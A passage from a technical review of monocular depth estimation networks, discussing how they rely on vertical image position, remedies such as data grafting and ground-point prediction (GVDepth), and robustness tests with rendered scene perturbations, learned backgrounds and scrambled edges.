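The experiment with pasted cars did not show why the four networks relied on vertical image position. Van Dijk and de Croon suspected that the cause was either KITTI's uniform training images or convolution. They suggested that data augmentation (altering training images to add variety) could correct the problem if the images were the cause. Some later researchers rearrange the training images so that vertical position predicts depth less well. Others keep the cue but supply the camera's height and angle, so that it still works when the camera changes. Both approaches lower average errors, but nobody seems to have tested either one on images with a fridge pasted into them.

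### Data grafting

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, suspect an imbalance in the training data. Nearly every complete street image shows near things low and far things high, while examples that favour another cue are rarer. Their remedy, data grafting, builds a training image from horizontal bands of two others:

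1. Take a training image and pick a second one at random from the same batch, the group of images that the network processes together.
2. Draw a ratio r from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a probability of 20%. If r is 0, leave the image unchanged.
3. Otherwise, keep the top fraction r of the first image and fill the remaining rows with the same rows of the second.
4. Half of the time, swap the two bands, so that the lower one ends up on top.

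Only the swap breaks the link between row and depth, because each band stays at its original height until then. About 40% of the training images have swapped bands. For example, in an image with 375 rows, the horizon at row 180 and an r of 0.6, the wheels of a car 10 m away touch the road at row 299, 119 pixels below the horizon. The swap moves them up to row 74. The correct distance is still 10 m, but row 74 is far above the usual horizon, where the position formula gives no distance.

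The network learns from stereo pairs, as MonoDepth did, so its training error depends on matching the two views. In a rectified pair, every point appears in the same row of both images, shifted only sideways, by a distance d. Moving the same rows in the same way in both images keeps matching points in a shared row and leaves d unchanged, so Z = bf/d still gives the right depth. Peng and colleagues therefore apply the same ratio and the same swap to both views.

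Most other rearrangements lack this protection. A point 10 m away shifts by 39 pixels between KITTI's two cameras. If a rectangular patch from another stereo pair replaces the same area in both views, any such point less than 39 pixels from one side of the patch has its match outside the patch, where the image shows something unrelated. In a patch 200 pixels wide, this affects about a fifth of the area. A band avoids the problem because it spans the whole width of the image. Tilting both images would also disrupt matching, since matching points would no longer share a row. In video, points move vertically even in unedited frames. When the car drives forward by 1 m, the point where an object 10 m away touches the ground moves down by 13 pixels and may cross the seam between two bands.

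Peng and colleagues compared grafting with three common augmentations on KITTI. Cutout and random erasing overwrite a rectangle of the image, and CutMix fills a rectangle with part of another image.

| Augmentation | Abs Rel |
|---|---|
| None of these | 0.107 |
| Random erasing | 0.115 |
| Cutout | 0.106 |
| CutMix | 0.105 |
| Data grafting | 0.102 |

They attribute grafting's lead to the weaker link between position and depth and to the stereo mismatches that the other methods create at the edges of their rectangles. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because grafting differs from CutMix in both respects. Grafting without the swap would be a better control, because it would keep the stereo matches intact and leave every band in its original rows.

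Some of the gain may come from having more varied images, which could help a network whichever cue it used. With grafting and two other improvements, the network reached an Abs Rel of 0.096 when trained on half of the data. Without grafting, it needed all of the data to reach the same score.

The network might still use vertical position in a modified form. Within each band, lower rows still tend to show nearer things, and after a swap the seam can be at only four heights. A network that located the seam could shift its old rule by the right number of rows. Repeating the tests with resized and repositioned cars could have shown whether apparent size had gained any influence, but Peng and colleagues did not do this.

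Their network also transferred better to indoor scenes. After training on KITTI alone, its error on NYUv2 was 0.247, compared with 0.298 for the network it was based on. But this result is for the full model, which also learns from the best of its own predictions and has a redesigned architecture with extra depth outputs. On KITTI, the new architecture alone lowered the error to 0.103, almost as much as grafting alone did, so the indoor improvement can't all be credited to grafting.

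### Scrambled images and protected columns

*Towards Better Data Exploitation in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use rearranged images with video. The method splits an image at a random height and swaps the top and bottom parts, then does the same with the left and right parts. The depth network receives this scrambled image, but the program puts its depth map back in order before using it to compare the original video frames, so the frames still match. On its own, this change lowered the Abs Rel of Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, from 0.115 to 0.109.

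To look more directly at what the network had learned, they also gave a scrambled image to two versions of it, one trained with scrambling and one without. The version trained without scrambling failed to recover the layout of the scene, especially in regions with no road to provide clues. The other version recovered the depths in those regions. This suggests that training with scrambling made the network less dependent on the normal arrangement of a street, but the evidence is one example shown in the paper, altered in the same way as the training images.

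The same paper's second augmentation enlarges an image by a factor of 1.2 to 2, randomly crops it to its original dimensions and treats everything in it as nearer by that factor. In an image enlarged 1.5 times, a car is 1.5 times as tall and its wheels are 1.5 times as far below the horizon, so both cues correctly indicate a shorter distance. But the crop also moves the horizon, so the image row alone no longer gives the distance. This augmentation reduced the error to 0.108, slightly lower than with scrambling.

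*Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth* (2022) applies van Dijk and de Croon's results in the opposite way. It modifies CutDepth, which covers a rectangle of the training image with the correct depth for that area. Because networks rely on vertical position, the modified version always covers a full-height strip, which keeps the vertical arrangement intact. On NYUv2, the baseline scored 0.101, ordinary CutDepth 0.102 and the full-height strips 0.098.

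One study lowered the average error by weakening the cue, and another lowered it by protecting the cue. These results are compatible because the networks and datasets differ, and the strips clearly helped at only one of the four width settings. Together they show that a lower average error does not establish which cue a network uses.

### Predicting a point on the ground

Koledić and colleagues regard vertical position as a good cue that depends too much on the camera. By their calibration, KITTI's camera is 1.66 m above the road and the one in Waymo's driving dataset is 2.15 m above it. With a focal length of 721 pixels, a car 20 m from the higher camera touches the road 77 pixels below the horizon. A network that had learned KITTI's camera height as a constant would place this car 15.5 m away.

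Koledić and colleagues' network, GVDepth, predicts an image row for each pixel instead of a distance. This is the row of the ground directly below whatever the pixel shows. For a pixel on a car's roof, it is the row where the road under that part of the car would appear. The position formula then converts the row into a depth, using the camera's known focal length, height and pitch. If the camera changes, only the numbers in the formula have to change. Koledić and colleagues limit the depth to 80 m, because the depth given by the formula goes to infinity at the horizon. They also extend the image virtually below its lower edge, for objects so close that the ground beneath them is out of view.

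Earlier ground-plane methods used the known camera position mainly for the road itself. GEDepth, for example, computes

D = A · D_ground + (1 − A) · D_other

where D_ground is the depth of a flat road at that pixel, D_other is an ordinary depth estimate, and A is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network chooses for each pixel. Koledić and colleagues found that A becomes little more than a mask of the road, so the camera parameters do not help with obstacles. After training on KITTI, GEDepth and GVDepth both scored 0.057 there, but on DDAD, another driving dataset, GEDepth scored 0.195 and GVDepth 0.118.

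GVDepth also makes a second estimate, which Koledić and colleagues associate with apparent size. It predicts depth as if every camera had the same focal length, then multiplies the result by the ratio of the real focal length to that standard one. The network estimates an uncertainty for each of its two depths and combines them:

D = (σ_p · Z_s + σ_s · Z_p) / (σ_s + σ_p)

Z_s and Z_p are the depths from size and position, and σ_s and σ_p are their uncertainties. Each depth is multiplied by the other one's uncertainty, so the more certain estimate gets more weight. If size indicates 24 m with an uncertainty of 3 and position indicates 20 m with an uncertainty of 1, the result is 21 m. During training, a high uncertainty reduces the penalty for an error but adds a separate penalty, so the network can't lower its total penalty by predicting high uncertainty everywhere. In one example, the uncertainty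 of the position estimate was much higher for a car whose ground contact point was hidden.

### How well each cue transfers

To compare the cues, Koledić and colleagues also trained networks that each used only one of the two representations. The baseline predicts depth directly, without correcting for the camera, but its training images included the same random crops and changes of scale. The table gives Abs Rel after training on KITTI alone.

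| Tested on | Camera height | Baseline | Size | Position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.66 m | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| DrivingStereo | 1.74 m | 0.256 | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Waymo | 2.15 m | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Argoverse | 1.68 m | 0.463 | 0.105 | 0.147 | 0.105 |
| DDAD | 1.46 m | 0.161 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.118 |

The four networks perform almost equally well on KITTI, but on images from other cameras the baseline's errors are up to four times as large as the combined network's. The combined network is also competitive with models trained on far more data. After training on 168,000 DrivingStereo images, it had an error of 0.070 on KITTI. Metric3D, which was trained on 8 million images from many datasets, had an error of 0.079 at a comparable resolution and 0.054 at the higher resolution it was designed for.

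Koledić and colleagues conclude that position generally transfers better than size, with rare exceptions, but their complete results are less one-sided. They trained on each of the five datasets and tested on the other four, and position had the lower Abs Rel in 13 of the 20 transfers. Those 13 include all eight transfers to or from Waymo, the dataset with the highest camera. Size did better in seven of the 12 transfers that didn't involve Waymo.

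This pattern also casts doubt on whether the size estimate uses only size. A car's apparent size hardly depends on the camera's height, so a network that used only size should handle Waymo fairly well. Koledić and colleagues suggest that the higher viewpoint changes how large objects appear. Alternatively, the "size" network may also use vertical position, since it corrects only for focal length and nothing in its training rules out other cues. A network that had learned Waymo's camera height as a constant and relied only on position would place everything in KITTI 1.3 times too far away (2.15/1.66), an error of about 0.29. The size network trained on Waymo scored 0.182 on KITTI, compared with 0.083 for the position network, so partial use of position is plausible. Shrinking a pasted car would test this directly, because only an estimate that uses size should change.

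Combining both estimates gave the lowest error in 14 of the 20 transfers. In the other six, all involving Waymo, position alone did better. Using position requires accurate camera parameters. When Koledić and colleagues added noise to the camera's height and pitch, errors rose for both the position network and the combined network, but less for the combined one.

### Later methods that use the camera's height

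Kumar and colleagues applied a similar idea to 3D object detectors in CHARM3R. Raising the camera by 0.76 m made the detector GUP Net place cars 0.63 m too near on average. A version that used only the ground formula, with the correct new height, placed them 0.55 m too far away. CHARM3R averages the two estimates, which almost eliminated the mean error and raised average precision from 7.2 to 27.3. A detector trained at the new height reached 62.3, and *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, acknowledges that CHARM3R does not fully solve the problem.

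Kumar and colleagues present a proof that the ground formula must overestimate distance when the camera rises. The proof neglects how far the contact point moves down in the image, but this movement exactly cancels the error. If the camera rises by ΔY and the detector finds the contact point correctly, the formula gives

f(Y + ΔY) / (fY/Z + fΔY/Z) = Z

which is the true distance. The overestimate of 0.55 m therefore probably means that the detector placed contact points too high in the image, as if it had only partly adjusted to the new camera.

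When the detector learned how to weight its two estimates, its average precision was 9.5, much worse than with a plain average. Kumar and colleagues explain that the weights overfit to the training height. In GVDepth, by contrast, learned uncertainties did better than a plain average (an error of 0.070 against 0.082 on KITTI after training on DrivingStereo). One likely reason is that GVDepth's random crops and scale changes imitate different cameras during training, while CHARM3R's training images all come from one height.

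Other methods supply the ground plane as an extra input and let the network learn how to use it. *DAPM* (2026), designed for drones, computes the depth that flat ground would have, given the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view. It uses this depth to guide its predictions without constraining them, because real terrain is uneven and measurements of the camera's position contain errors.

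In *Camera Pose Matters* (2020), Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes had already combined such an input with more varied training images. They simulated camera rotations and recomputed the depth of every pixel for the new view. They also gave the network a depth map of an empty room, with only a floor and a ceiling, as seen from the camera's known height and angle. Each change improved depth estimates for unusual camera angles, and the two together worked best. Repeating the training images taken at rare angles did not help.

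### Training data or convolution

Most of this evidence suggests that the training data are the main reason networks rely on vertical position. Liu, Kong and colleagues changed only the training images of a convolutional network, and it then handled regions in unusual places. DenseDepth, also convolutional, responded to relative size after training on indoor scenes but did poorly on the same test after training on KITTI.

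Changing the architecture but not the training data had less effect in tests by Kumar and colleagues. They compared GUP Net with DEVIANT, a detector whose convolutions are designed to respond consistently when an object's depth changes. Both were trained at the same camera height. When the camera was raised by 0.76 m, they made nearly the same error, placing cars 0.63 m and 0.65 m too near. Both are detectors, so they may not behave like networks that produce depth maps.

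Convolution alone also doesn't easily explain why a network would prefer to use image position, because it applies the same filters everywhere and a filter has no direct information about which row it is in. Zhao and colleagues point out that a convolutional network can use a camera angle given as a plain number only through effects at the image border. They found that this input worked less well than the map of an empty room. Convolution may still make size harder to use, because a filter that responds to a large car does not automatically respond to a small one.

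One way to test the two explanations directly would be to retrain MonoDepth on images from many camera heights and angles, then repeat the experiment with resized and repositioned cars. If size began to affect the predicted distance, the uniform training data would be the cause. If size still had no effect, the architecture or the stereo training would be more likely explanations.

### What either method would do with a fridge

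Peng, Koledić, Liu and their colleagues measured accuracy on existing datasets without pasting in novel objects, and no later study seems to have tested their networks that way. Koledić and colleagues measured errors separately for different classes of object and found that the position network was accurate for many of them, not just for the road. But these classes are common in driving datasets.

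GVDepth's representation would not by itself prevent MonoDepth's error with the fridge. If the network mistook the fridge for road, it would predict that each pixel's ground point lies in that pixel's own row, because a piece of road is its own ground point. The position formula would turn these rows into the depth of the road behind the fridge, as in MonoDepth's depth map. Correct camera parameters would only make the depth of that road more accurate. The uncertainty estimate might not reveal the error either, because the network learns it from errors on its training images, where road is easy and fridges do not occur.

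Data grafting might slightly reduce the network's reliance on the dark-edge shortcut, although Peng and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Usually the dark strip under a car moves with the car, so the shortcut still works, but sometimes a seam cuts through a car. In the earlier example, with the seam at row 225, a car 20 m away would extend from row 185 to row 239. Grafting would keep the upper 40 rows of the car and replace its wheels and shadow with part of another street. The stereo views would still give the correct depth for the remaining piece, so the network would have to learn that an obstacle can exist without a dark base.

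The network could meet this demand by learning what windows and car roofs look like, which would not help it with a fridge. One test would be to train the same network with and without grafting, then run both versions on a car and a fridge without shadows. The results would show whether grafting had weakened the shortcut in general or only for cars.

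## Objects given new shapes, materials and surroundings in rendered scenes

Rendering a whole scene by computer avoids the missing shadows and mismatched lighting of pasted images, because the same program draws the objects, lighting and shadows. The program also records the true depth of every pixel. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses rendering to build PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation), a test that changes one aspect of a scene at a time.

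### Twelve changes and nine networks

The scenes come from Infinigen, a program that generates photorealistic rooms and landscapes from randomised code. Each of the 38 scenes has a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as its object of interest. Nugent and colleagues applied up to 12 kinds of change to each scene, with up to 60 settings for each kind, producing 13,693 variations.

| Change | What happens in the scene | True depth on the object |
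|---|---|---|
| Focal length | The camera zooms and moves so that the object keeps roughly its size in the image | Changes |
| Roll | The camera turns about its line of sight | Rotates with the image |
| Pan and tilt | The camera turns sideways, up or down | Changes |
| Object material | The object gets a new material, such as metal for wood | Stays the same |
| Scene materials | Everything in the scene gets a new material | Stays the same |
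| Lighting | Lights appear, disappear, or change in strength, colour or type | Stays the same |
| Object rotation | The object turns | Changes |
| Object translation | The object moves | Changes |
| Resizing | The object grows and the camera moves so that the object covers the same pixels | Changes only in scale |
| Occlusion | A cage of thin bars hides 10% to 40% of the object | Is missing behind the bars |
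| Deformation | The object changes shape, for example by opening its doors or twisting | Changes |
| Unusual background | The object stands somewhere unlikely, such as a chair under water | Stays the same |

The nine networks are MiDaS, both versions of Depth Anything, Marigold, ZoeDepth, UniDepthV2, Metric3D V2, Depth Pro and MoGe. None was trained on Infinigen scenes. People can easily judge depth in these renderings, so a large error is probably not due to the images being artificial. But most of the objects are of familiar kinds, and none of the scenes shows a street.

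### Error, instability and self-inconsistency

PDE reports three scores. In the formulas below, Δ measures the difference between two depth maps, here using Abs Rel. The network predicts x₀ for the original scene and x₁ to x_N for the altered ones, and x̂ᵢ is the true depth map of scene i.

Average error: μ = 1/(N+1) · Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ Δ(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)

Accuracy instability: σ = 1/N · Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ (Δ(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) − μ)²

Self-inconsistency: κ = 1/N · Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ Δ(xᵢ, x₀)²

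Instability measures how much the size of the error varies from one version of the scene to the next. Self-inconsistency measures how much the predictions themselves change, regardless of the true depth. A network that was 2% wrong in every version, but in a different place each time, would have an instability of zero and a high self-inconsistency. Self-inconsistency makes sense only if the right answer stays the same, apart from a rotation or a change of scale. Nugent and colleagues computed it for five of the changes, and only for the five networks whose depth has no unknown shift.

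The results tables give no unit for Abs Rel, but the values must be percentages. Depth Pro's average error is 1.24, and in another table 88.55% of its pixels are within a factor of 1.25^0.125 (about 2.8%) of the true depth. If 1.24 were a fraction, the error would be 124%, which is impossible to reconcile with that result. The formula implies that the published instabilities are variances, but this is less clear. The corresponding table for root-mean-square error gives both error and instability in centimetres, and a variance would be in square centimetres, so the tables probably contain square roots of σ and κ.

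### Which changes disturb the predictions

The next table gives the results, in per cent, for 11 of the 12 changes. Error and instability are averages over all nine networks, and self-inconsistency is an average over five.

| Change | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Resizing | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Object translation | 1.75 | 0.26 | – |
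| Object rotation | 1.74 | 0.31 | – |
| Object material | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| Pan and tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
| Occlusion | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
| Scene materials | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Deformation | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
| Roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Focal length | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |

Changing the lighting made little difference, even though the new lights cast strong shadows. This is encouraging, since MonoDepth needed a dark strip at the base of an object. But it does not repeat the MonoDepth test, because none of the 12 changes removes only the shadow at an object's base.

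Nugent and colleagues write that unfamiliar combinations of material and shape, such as a chair made of floor tiles, caused high error and instability in many networks. Their averages only partly support this, because the error was about the same after a change of materials as after a change of lighting, although the predictions moved more (2.04% against 1.44% when the whole scene changed). The new materials evidently altered the predicted shapes without making them much worse on average. Depth Anything V2 was the most stable network when all the materials changed, with an instability of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for Depth Pro.

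Deformation had the lowest average error of all and the third-highest instability. Opening a cabinet's doors changes its true shape, and some shapes are harder than others, so this instability doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies on a fixed cabinet shape.

The cage of thin bars led to some predicted shapes that no real chair could have. Depth Anything V2 recovered the shape of a chair correctly through a few bars. With more bars, the model predicted a nearly vertical seat, although the front legs supporting it were still visible.

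Roll had the highest average error. In one scene with a fish, Depth Pro did better than UniDepthV2 at small angles but worse at large ones, where it placed the middle of the fish closest to the camera instead of the head. Different training can reduce this sensitivity considerably. Tang and colleagues found the same weakness in tests with rotated photographs, and trained a network on extra tasks whose answers do not depend on roll, such as matching shadows to objects and judging which of two objects is larger. For rolls of up to 90 degrees, the network's Abs Rel was 0.106, lower than with training on rotated images, and its error on level images did not rise.

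The networks' difficulty with focal length is surprising, because assuming the wrong focal length would not by itself worsen their PDE scores. If a desk's near edge is 2 m from the camera and its far edge is 3 m away, doubling the focal length and moving the camera back until the near edge is at 4 m leaves that edge looking as wide as before and puts the far edge at 5 m. A network that assumed the old focal length would place the edges at 2 m and 2.5 m. Both depths are half the true ones, and PDE's scoring ignores errors in overall scale. The errors in the table must therefore come from further distortions. In one example, a new focal length warped the desk in Depth Pro's depth map but not in MoGe's, although MoGe's scores for this change were about 25% worse overall.

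When a network must predict absolute distances, focal length causes a second, simpler problem. Cropping a photograph and enlarging the crop by a factor s makes everything in it look s times as large, while its distance stays the same. A network that still assumed the original focal length would divide every distance by s. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) reports that current metric depth models do respond to a digital zoom as if the camera had moved towards the scene.

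### The desk with a bump

Nugent and colleagues also built some objects by hand with unexpected shapes. One is a desk with a subtle bump in its surface that a person can see. Depth Pro reconstructs the bump, but at slightly the wrong size. UniDepthV2 reconstructs the desk as almost completely flat, which Nugent and colleagues describe as closer to the expected distribution of real objects.

The flat desk that UniDepthV2 predicted resembles the flat road that MonoDepth predicted where a fridge stood. Both depth maps show the surface that would normally be there instead of the unusual object or shape. MonoDepth's error was larger, because it missed the whole fridge, while UniDepthV2 detected the desk and missed only the bump on it. The position formula does not help with the bump, which does not touch the ground, so a network has to detect it from shading and from how it bends the pattern on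 the desk.

UniDepthV2's error may come from a scene prior that desks are flat. The network may instead smooth over small details of every kind, and the rest of the benchmark gives some support for this. Depth Pro was also better at the fine structure of chairs, and its lead over UniDepthV2 and MoGe shrank when Nugent and colleagues ignored the pixels near the edges of objects. Testing UniDepthV2 on a book as high as the bump, lying on the same desk, would help to separate the two explanations. If the network reproduced the book but not the bump, the problem would be the bump's unusual shape rather than its small size.

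One desk is little evidence of how the two networks compare in general. Wu and colleagues, from the same group, designed a score called RelNormal that is sensitive to such bumps. For many pairs of small patches, it compares the angle between the two surfaces in the prediction with the angle in the true depth map, then averages the differences. Over nine datasets, Depth Pro scored 0.36 and UniDepthV2 0.37, where lower is better. Those datasets contain few surfaces as odd as the bumpy desk, but the scores show no general gap between the networks in predicting the local shape of surfaces.

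As with the fridge, the mistake would barely change the average error. If a network missed a bump that brings 5% of the desk's pixels 3 cm closer, at a distance of 2 m, its error on the desk would rise by less than 0.08 percentage points, compared with UniDepthV2's average error of 1.40%.

For objects like the desk and for the unusual backgrounds, the appendix uses a plot instead of a table to compare the errors of Depth Pro, UniDepthV2 and MoGe before and after each change. Odd shapes increased the error proportionally more than odd backgrounds did, but Nugent and colleagues judge all three networks "decently robust" to both. The odd shapes were tested on desks and cabinets and the odd backgrounds on chairs, so part of the difference could come from the type of furniture.

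### A good shape at the wrong distance

Before scoring a depth map, Nugent and colleagues multiply the predicted depths (or disparities) by a scale a and add a shift b, chosen to fit the true values on the object's pixels alone. This focuses the score on the object's shape but removes any error in its distance. Suppose a desk extends from 3.0 to 3.8 m from the camera and a network predicts 5.0 to 5.4 m, with everything in between in proportion. Setting a = 2 and b = −7 then makes the prediction match the true depths exactly, so the network receives a perfect score for a desk that is almost 2 m too far away and half as deep as it should be.

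The adjustment could even hide a missed object. Suppose a box 1.2 m high stands on a road with its flat front facing a camera 10 m away, mounted at KITTI's height of 1.65 m. Every pixel on the front has a true depth of 10 m. A network that missed the box, as MonoDepth missed the fridge, would predict road depths that rise from 10 m at the base to 37 m at the top. The best fit is then a = 0 and b = 10, which gives zero error. If the fit could change only the scale, the remaining error would be about 32%. PDE's chairs and fish are not flat, so the adjustment hides less of the error in the real scores. Still, a low error in PDE is evidence about an object's shape, and only weak evidence that a planner could rely on the depth map to avoid the object.

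A chair made twice as large and placed twice as far away covers the same pixels, so only its surroundings reveal the change. A network that relied on a typical size for chairs would predict the same distance as before, while one that used the surroundings would predict double. Van Dijk and de Croon performed nearly the same experiment with cars. In the rendered scenes, however, the fit removes the difference between the two predictions, so both networks would score equally well, and the low errors for resizing do not show which cue a network uses. Scoring the rendered scenes again without the fit could show this.

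The appendix gives scores for five networks using a scale but no shift. The errors roughly doubled, from 1.24% to 2.29% for Depth Pro and from 1.40% to 2.83% for UniDepthV2. Roll and focal length remained difficult, but the conclusion that occlusion is hard depends on including the shift. For the same five networks, the error for occlusion was above average with the shift (1.81% against 1.64%) but the lowest of all 11 changes without it (3.00% against an average of 3.31%).

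Tests on real photographs suggest that rescaling depth maps before scoring them can hide large errors. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 metric networks on 4,406 images and counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Depth Pro, the most accurate network in PDE, failed on 44.0% of images when it had to estimate the focal length and on 31.4% when it received the true one. Multiplying each depth map by the best single number reduced Depth Pro's failure rate to 0.4% and UniDepthV2's from 21.6% to 0.1%. Across all the networks, 78.8% of the failures had a nearly correct structure and only the wrong scale.

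Their correction is also stricter than PDE's because it applies one number to the whole image. If a network predicts that an object is too far back relative to the floor and walls, the object stays in the wrong place after the correction, whereas a separate fit to each object would move it to the right distance before the error is measured.

### Changing only the background

PDE's unusual backgrounds did little harm to three recent networks, but an earlier experiment found a much stronger dependence on surroundings. In *Background Prompting for Improved Object Depth*, Baradad, Li and colleagues (2023) cut objects out of their images and searched for the background that would help a depth network best estimate the objects' shapes.

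The image that the network receives is

C = M·I + (1 − M)·B

where I is the original image, M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and B is the new background. Baradad and colleagues kept the depth network itself frozen and used its errors on synthetic household objects to adjust only B. They counted errors on the object's pixels alone, so the background did not have to look like anything in particular. In one version, a single background serves every object. In another, a small network designs a background to suit the object's outline.

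Depth error here is the root-mean-square error after fitting a scale but no shift, with the true depths rescaled to an average of 5, so an error of 0.25 is about 5% of the average distance. DPT's error on new synthetic objects was 1.27 on a plain white background and 0.27 on the single learned background. For the convolutional version of MiDaS, the learned background reduced the error from 1.10 to 0.32.

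Most of this improvement may come from the way disparity is converted to depth rather than from how the networks interpret the object. DPT and MiDaS output disparity, and the conversion first rescales it so that the lowest value in the whole image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then raises anything below 0.05 to 0.05 and inverts the result. If an object's disparities run from 0.8 to 1.0 and the background includes a point at 0, the object's depths run from 1 to 1.25. If nothing in the image is below 0.8, they run from 1 to 20. A new background can therefore greatly change the object's computed depth even when the network's output on the object stays the same. Baradad and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method makes disparity networks produce usable depth, but this makes it harder to tell how surroundings affect the networks' interpretation of the object.

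Omnidata, a network trained on renderings of indoor scenes, is a better case because it predicts depth directly. The table gives its error with five kinds of background.

| Background | Synthetic household objects | Real objects (HNDR dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| The object's original background | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Random photograph of a place | 0.74 | 0.71 |

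The object's pixels were the same in every row, yet the error on the synthetic objects varied by a factor of three, so Omnidata's estimate of an object's shape clearly depends on more than the object itself. The effect on real objects was much smaller, and on two other datasets the single learned background made almost no difference (0.36 instead of 0.35, and 0.59 in both cases).

The learned backgrounds hint at what the networks use from an object's surroundings. When Baradad and colleagues ran the networks on the single background with no object in front of it, the output showed a ground plane. The backgrounds designed for a particular outline produced something like a box aligned with the object. The four KITTI networks also needed ground to place a car, and Baradad and colleagues cite van Dijk and de Croon's results on this point. A floor under an object gives the network a surface of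 known slope to which it can attach the object's lower edge.

An optimised image can affect a network in ways that have no counterpart in real scenes, as adversarial perturbations do. The poor results with random photographs are harder to explain this way, since nobody optimised those photographs. But a chair pasted over a photograph of a beach has the wrong perspective and lighting for its surroundings, a long-standing problem with cut-and-paste images. In PDE, the underwater chair was rendered as part of the scene. That difference, together with newer networks and a more forgiving fit, could explain why the unusual backgrounds in PDE had so little effect.

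The depth a network estimates for the rest of a scene also depends on the objects in it. HAMMER, one of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, contains six scenes in which a robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once over a table with objects on it and once over the empty table. Adding the objects reduced the average error in scale for 10 of the 11 networks. The objects added texture and geometry as well as familiar sizes, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

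## Lines and pictures that networks mistake for solid shapes

MonoDepth missed a fridge that had no dark bottom edge but detected a plain black triangle that had one. A network that infers objects from surface features should also predict solid shapes where there are none. Two studies test recent networks for this error, one by drawing false edges into photographs and the other by collecting photographs of street art that looks three-dimensional.

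### Edges in the wrong place

Some edges in a photograph mark the boundary of an object. Others come from shadows, reflections or printed patterns and imply no change in depth. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Collapse*, tested whether depth networks tell the two apart, with a method they call Scrambled Edges. It finds the 15 largest connected edge segments in a photograph, rotates each one at random by up to 60 degrees, and shifts it by up to a quarter of the image's width and height. It then darkens the image along the segment's new position. With brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the altered image is

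I′ = max(I − 0.8·M, 0)

where I is the original image and M is 1 on the moved edges and 0 elsewhere. The new lines are conspicuous but follow the outline of nothing in the scene.

Any heavy damage to an image could change its depth map, so Zhang and colleagues compared scrambling the positions of edges with two controls. The first adds fine random noise to the whole image, with the same root-mean-square change in brightness as the scrambling. If only the amount of damage mattered, this noise would disturb the depth map just as much. The second changes the brightness and colour of the edges without moving them, which would have the same effect as scrambling if conspicuous edges were enough.

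For each altered image, Zhang and colleagues compared the depth map with the same network's map for the original photograph. They rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and took the root-mean-square difference. The table's last column gives results for 6,852 KITTI images, and the other results are for 1,449 indoor photographs from NYUv2. The last three columns give the difference as a multiple of the difference under noise.

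| Network | Change under noise | Change under scrambled edges | Edges altered in place | Scrambled edges | Scrambled edges, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDaS v2.1 (convolutional) | 0.130 | 0.244 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| DPT | 0.077 | 0.181 | 1.31 | 2.34 | 2.08 |
| Depth Anything | 0.057 | 0.116 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1.40 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.070 | 0.225 | 1.71 | 3.20 | 2.48 |

Depth Anything V2 was the most affected relative to noise, with a change 3.2 times as large. The older MiDaS changed slightly more in absolute terms, but noise disturbed it too, so its ratio is lower. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that learning from unlabelled images makes networks depend more on edges. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both versions of Depth Anything build on DINOv2 and the second changed almost twice as much as the first.

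Marigold and DepthFM, which generate depth maps step by step as image generators do, had lower ratios of 1.55 and 1.11. A low ratio can mean that a network resists false edges or that noise disturbs it badly. The published comparison gives only the ratios for these two networks, so it does not show which explanation applies.

Further tests separated the changes that make up a scrambled edge. For Depth Anything V2, darkening the edges without moving them gave a ratio of 1.95. Darkening and shifting them gave 3.15, and darkening and rotating them on the spot gave 3.18, so either movement alone had nearly the full effect. In the other three networks, rotation mattered more than shifting. The wrong position of an edge therefore seems to cause much of the effect. However, the comparison with edges altered in place is less exact than the one with noise, because Zhang and colleagues do not describe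 matching the strength of that alteration to that of the scrambled edges.

DPT also turned some of the false lines into steps in the depth map. With the lines at full strength, the predicted depth changed markedly across the line at 36% of the marked pixels. When the lines were a quarter as dark, this share fell to 6% and the ratio fell from 2.34 to 1.37.

### How far the damage spreads

To test whether the errors stay near the false lines, Zhang and colleagues replaced DPT's depth at every marked pixel with its depth from the clean image. This removed only 47% of the change. They conclude that a false edge disturbs the whole scene and that repairing the depth map locally cannot undo it.

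The lines cover about 36% of the image. If the change had been spread evenly over the image, restoring those pixels would have reduced the root-mean-square difference by only 20% (since √0.64 = 0.8), rather than 47%. The errors were therefore concentrated on the lines, although a good deal lay outside them.

Some of that outside error could come from the rescaling. Suppose the disparities in a clean depth map run from 2 to 10 and a false line adds a point at 12. A pixel with a disparity of 6 then moves from 0.5 to 0.4 on the rescaled map, although the network's output there has not changed. Fitting a scale and shift on the unmarked pixels would remove this effect and show how much of the scene really changed shape.

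The marks also make the test severe because they are large and dark. Subtracting 0.8 turns every pixel at or below that brightness black, so the lines hide most of what lies beneath them and the network must estimate depth there with little image information. Using fewer segments barely makes the test easier, because the five largest alone cover 28% of the image.

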